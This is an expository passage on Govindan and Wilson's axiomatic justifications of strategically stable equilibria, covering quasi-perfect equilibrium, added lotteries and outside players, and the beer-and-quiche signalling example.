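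As in G(1.5), the receiver must then choose between his plans at a point that play reaches. If everyone orders quiche, he is certain at that point that nobody will order beer. "Never duel" and "duel after beer only" both give him a payoff of 0.9, so planning to duel after beer is sequentially rational. Adding a lottery for the sender doesn't change this.

The original game tree for beer and quiche no longer fits the table, because it doesn't record what the receiver would have done after an order nobody placed. So the example doesn't contradict the theorem about two-player games. But the onlookers can't influence anybody, so it would be strange if their presence justified an unreasonable threat.

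Quasi-perfect equilibrium avoids the problem here too. In the tree where the sender first decides whether to choose "both quiche", the trembles make beer drinkers mostly surly, so "never duel" is strictly better against those trembles. This is one advantage of representing backward induction by quasi-perfect equilibrium, as Govindan and Wilson do in their axiomatic results.

### Robustness in every tree: the 2006 theorem

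Govindan and Wilson proved in 2006 that, in every finite game, if a theory's selection of equilibrium sets satisfies two assumptions, then each selected set is stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense, except that it need not be minimal. The first assumption is invariance to redundant strategies. The second, *strong backward induction*, requires each selected set to contain, for every sequence of vanishing trembles in every tree, a quasi-perfect equilibrium that those trembles support.

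The proof for two players is a general version of the lottery argument:

1. Choose any small tremble in the payoff table. For each player it specifies a completely mixed strategy τ, which shows how the player's mistakes are distributed.
2. Draw a tree in which each player first decides whether to use τ as a whole and, if not, chooses a pure strategy.
3. Require each player to choose τ with probability at least δ. At the later choice, allow each inferior strategy a probability of at most δ².
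4. As δ shrinks, inferior strategies become much less likely to come from the later choice than from τ. A quasi-perfect equilibrium supported by these trembles therefore shows that the selected set survives mistakes distributed according to τ.

Since τ was arbitrary, the set survives all small trembles in the table.

The argument has consequences even where backward induction seems to give a complete answer. In one of Govindan and Wilson's examples, two players take turns and see every move. Player 1 can stop for (1, 0). If she doesn't, player 2 can stop for (0, 2), and then player 1 can stop for (3, 0). If nobody has stopped, player 2 chooses between (0, 4) and (0, 0). By backward induction, both players stop at their first opportunity.

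Now suppose that player 1, after declining to stop, may choose a lottery. With probability 1 − δ it stops after all. With probability δ/4 it continues and then stops at her next turn, and with probability 3δ/4 it never stops. If player 2 gets to move, player 1 may have used this lottery, in which case she will probably let him reach the payoff of 4. In the only sequential equilibrium he stops with probability

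(8 + δ) / (12 − 3δ).

This is near 2/3 when δ is small, 0.81 when δ is 1/2, and near 1 when δ is near 1. Player 1 stops immediately in every case. But a solution that contains a sequential equilibrium of each tree must allow player 2 every probability between 2/3 and 1, although subgame perfection in the original tree allows only 1.

Govindan and Wilson recognise that this is uncomfortable, because Selten rejected threats that depend on an unstated ability to commit, and the lottery lets player 1 commit to a random plan halfway through the game. They answer that backward induction must also hold in the enlarged tree. That requirement restricts how she can use the lottery, but it doesn't show that she has one. The justification for including it has to come from the claim that a lottery over existing plans adds nothing to her options.

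The theorem also assumes a good deal of what it proves. Strong backward induction already requires the solution to withstand every tremble in every tree, and the proof transfers this robustness to the table. In an early draft, *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria* (2004), Govindan and Wilson compare the result with one of Kohlberg and Mertens's about a single equilibrium that uses every optimal strategy and survives every tremble in every equivalent tree. Such an equilibrium often doesn't exist. Govindan and Wilson's assumptions apply to sets of equilibria instead, and they can always be satisfied because Mertens's stable sets satisfy them.

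However, the set of all Nash equilibria also satisfies them. The theorem rules out a set containing only the equilibria in which everyone orders quiche, but it allows a theory to select all the equilibria. To choose between outcomes, a theory must also require smaller sets, such as connected ones.

### Two players and ordinary backward induction: the 2012 theorem

Govindan and Wilson (2012), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection for Generic Two‐Player Games*, did without the strong assumption about trembles. They consider closed, connected sets of equilibria and make three assumptions:

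- No equilibrium in a solution uses a weakly dominated strategy.
- Each solution contains at least one quasi-perfect equilibrium.
- Solutions stay the same when the game becomes part of a larger one that preserves the original players' possible strategies and expected payoffs, whatever the additional players do.

In two-player games with generic payoffs, every solution must then be a stable set in Mertens's sense. This conclusion is stronger than the 2006 one and requires only a weaker form of backward induction, but it covers far fewer games.

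The additional players, whom Govindan and Wilson call outsiders, make it possible to reproduce trembles that respond to the equilibrium. The KM-stable set in the guessing game failed to survive trembles of this kind. In the larger game, an original player may have an extra plan that amounts to a lottery over old plans, with odds that depend on the outsiders' choices. Because the outsiders can respond to what the original players do, the odds can vary with the original players' behavior.

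If a proposed solution doesn't contain a stable set, there is a rule for choosing trembles in response to equilibria that leaves no equilibrium in the set. Govindan and Wilson build this rule into a larger game by adding outside players. One has payoffs that make following the rule optimal, and another wants to copy the first. A quasi-perfect equilibrium in the proposed set would require the rule and the copied trembles to agree, which is impossible. Ordinary backward induction in all these larger games therefore implies robustness in the original game.

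### Any number of players: the 2025 theorem

In their 2025 paper, Govindan and Wilson extended the approach to any number of players. They kept the requirement that each solution contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium, and replaced the other requirements with two assumptions about irrelevant additions to a game, one for extra dominated strategies and one for extra players. Every solution of a tree with generic payoffs must then contain a Mertens-stable set. Because all equilibria in a connected set have the same outcome in such a tree, every selected outcome must be stable.

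Adding dominated strategies can conflict with admissibility, just as deleting them did in the discussion of stable sets. Suppose player 1 has only the strategy T, and player 2 gets 2 whether he plays L or R. Now add a strategy B that T strictly dominates:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Adding B breaks player 2's tie between L and R, so only (T, L) is admissible. If B instead gave player 2 a payoff of 0 from L and 1 from R, only (T, R) would be admissible. No solution can therefore satisfy admissibility and stay the same under both additions.

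One response is to give up admissibility. Govindan and Wilson show that if solutions must ignore all added dominated strategies that leave the Nash equilibria unchanged, and a similarly broad class of added players, then in generic trees the assumptions lead to components with a nonzero index. These are the sets that survive every small change in payoffs. Govindan and Wilson prefer a narrower class of additions, in which a new strategy counts as irrelevant only if the other players can treat it like a mixture of existing strategies when they form beliefs and rank their own choices. B would qualify if it gave player 2 the same payoff from L and R. Mertens's stable sets satisfy both this narrower requirement and admissibility.

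The extra strategies solve the problem of separate senders in beer and quiche. Suppose the weak player has a third option under which each type orders beer or quiche with equal probability. It pays her slightly less than randomising evenly herself, so it is dominated. After this option, the receiver gets 0.1 from dueling and 0.9 from not dueling, as he would if both types had randomised.

Let the weak player first decide whether to order quiche and, if not, choose between beer and the new option. She prefers the new option because it gives her quiche half of the time. If she mistakenly doesn't order quiche, she therefore almost always chooses the new option, which makes both types randomise evenly between beer and quiche. A beer drinker is then surly with probability 0.9, and any beer that the surly player orders by mistake raises this probability. The receiver therefore doesn't duel, so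 pooling on quiche fails.

This shortcut works because the weak and surly players never both move in the same play of the game. For more general trees, Govindan and Wilson also add outsiders. In their example, one outsider can take a certain payoff of 2 or choose Middle or Bottom, and taking the 2 is the only equilibrium outcome. A second outsider must believe that Middle is twice as likely as Bottom, since otherwise his response would tempt the first to give up the 2. Middle is then made to force the surly player to order beer, and Bottom to force the weak player to do so. An added dominated option lets the weak player trigger Bottom and is better for her than ordering beer directly. Mistakes by the surly player must then be at least twice as likely as mistakes by the weak one. With nine surly senders for every weak one, a beer drinker is at least eighteen times as likely to be surly as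 weak.

These additions leave every original player's decision problem intact in Govindan and Wilson's sense, but they are much less natural than letting player 1 choose in two steps in G(x). One type can now trigger the other's order, or a stranger's gamble can override it. A reader who thinks that weak and surly senders are different people, with unrelated mistakes, might reject the additions for that reason. That reader can use the theorem to identify which assumption to reject, but need not accept stability.

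Govindan and Wilson would have preferred to assume only a sequential equilibrium, which they regard as the mildest extension of subgame perfection to games with hidden moves, but their proof requires a quasi-perfect one. In the two-player theorem, solutions have to be stable sets, whereas here they only have to contain one. With more than two players, adding admissibility doesn't ensure that solutions are stable sets. Requiring solutions to be as small as possible would, but Govindan and Wilson see no reason in the theory of rational decisions to prefer small sets.

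Govindan and Wilson also show that dropping any one of the three assumptions can make the conclusion fail, although they don't know whether weaker versions would be enough. They haven't extended the theorem to games with ties. In an example they take from Mertens, backward induction leads player 1 to end the game immediately with payoffs (0, 0), but the only stable set contains equilibria with infinitely many different outcomes. For such games, they say the right concept might be slightly weaker than stability.
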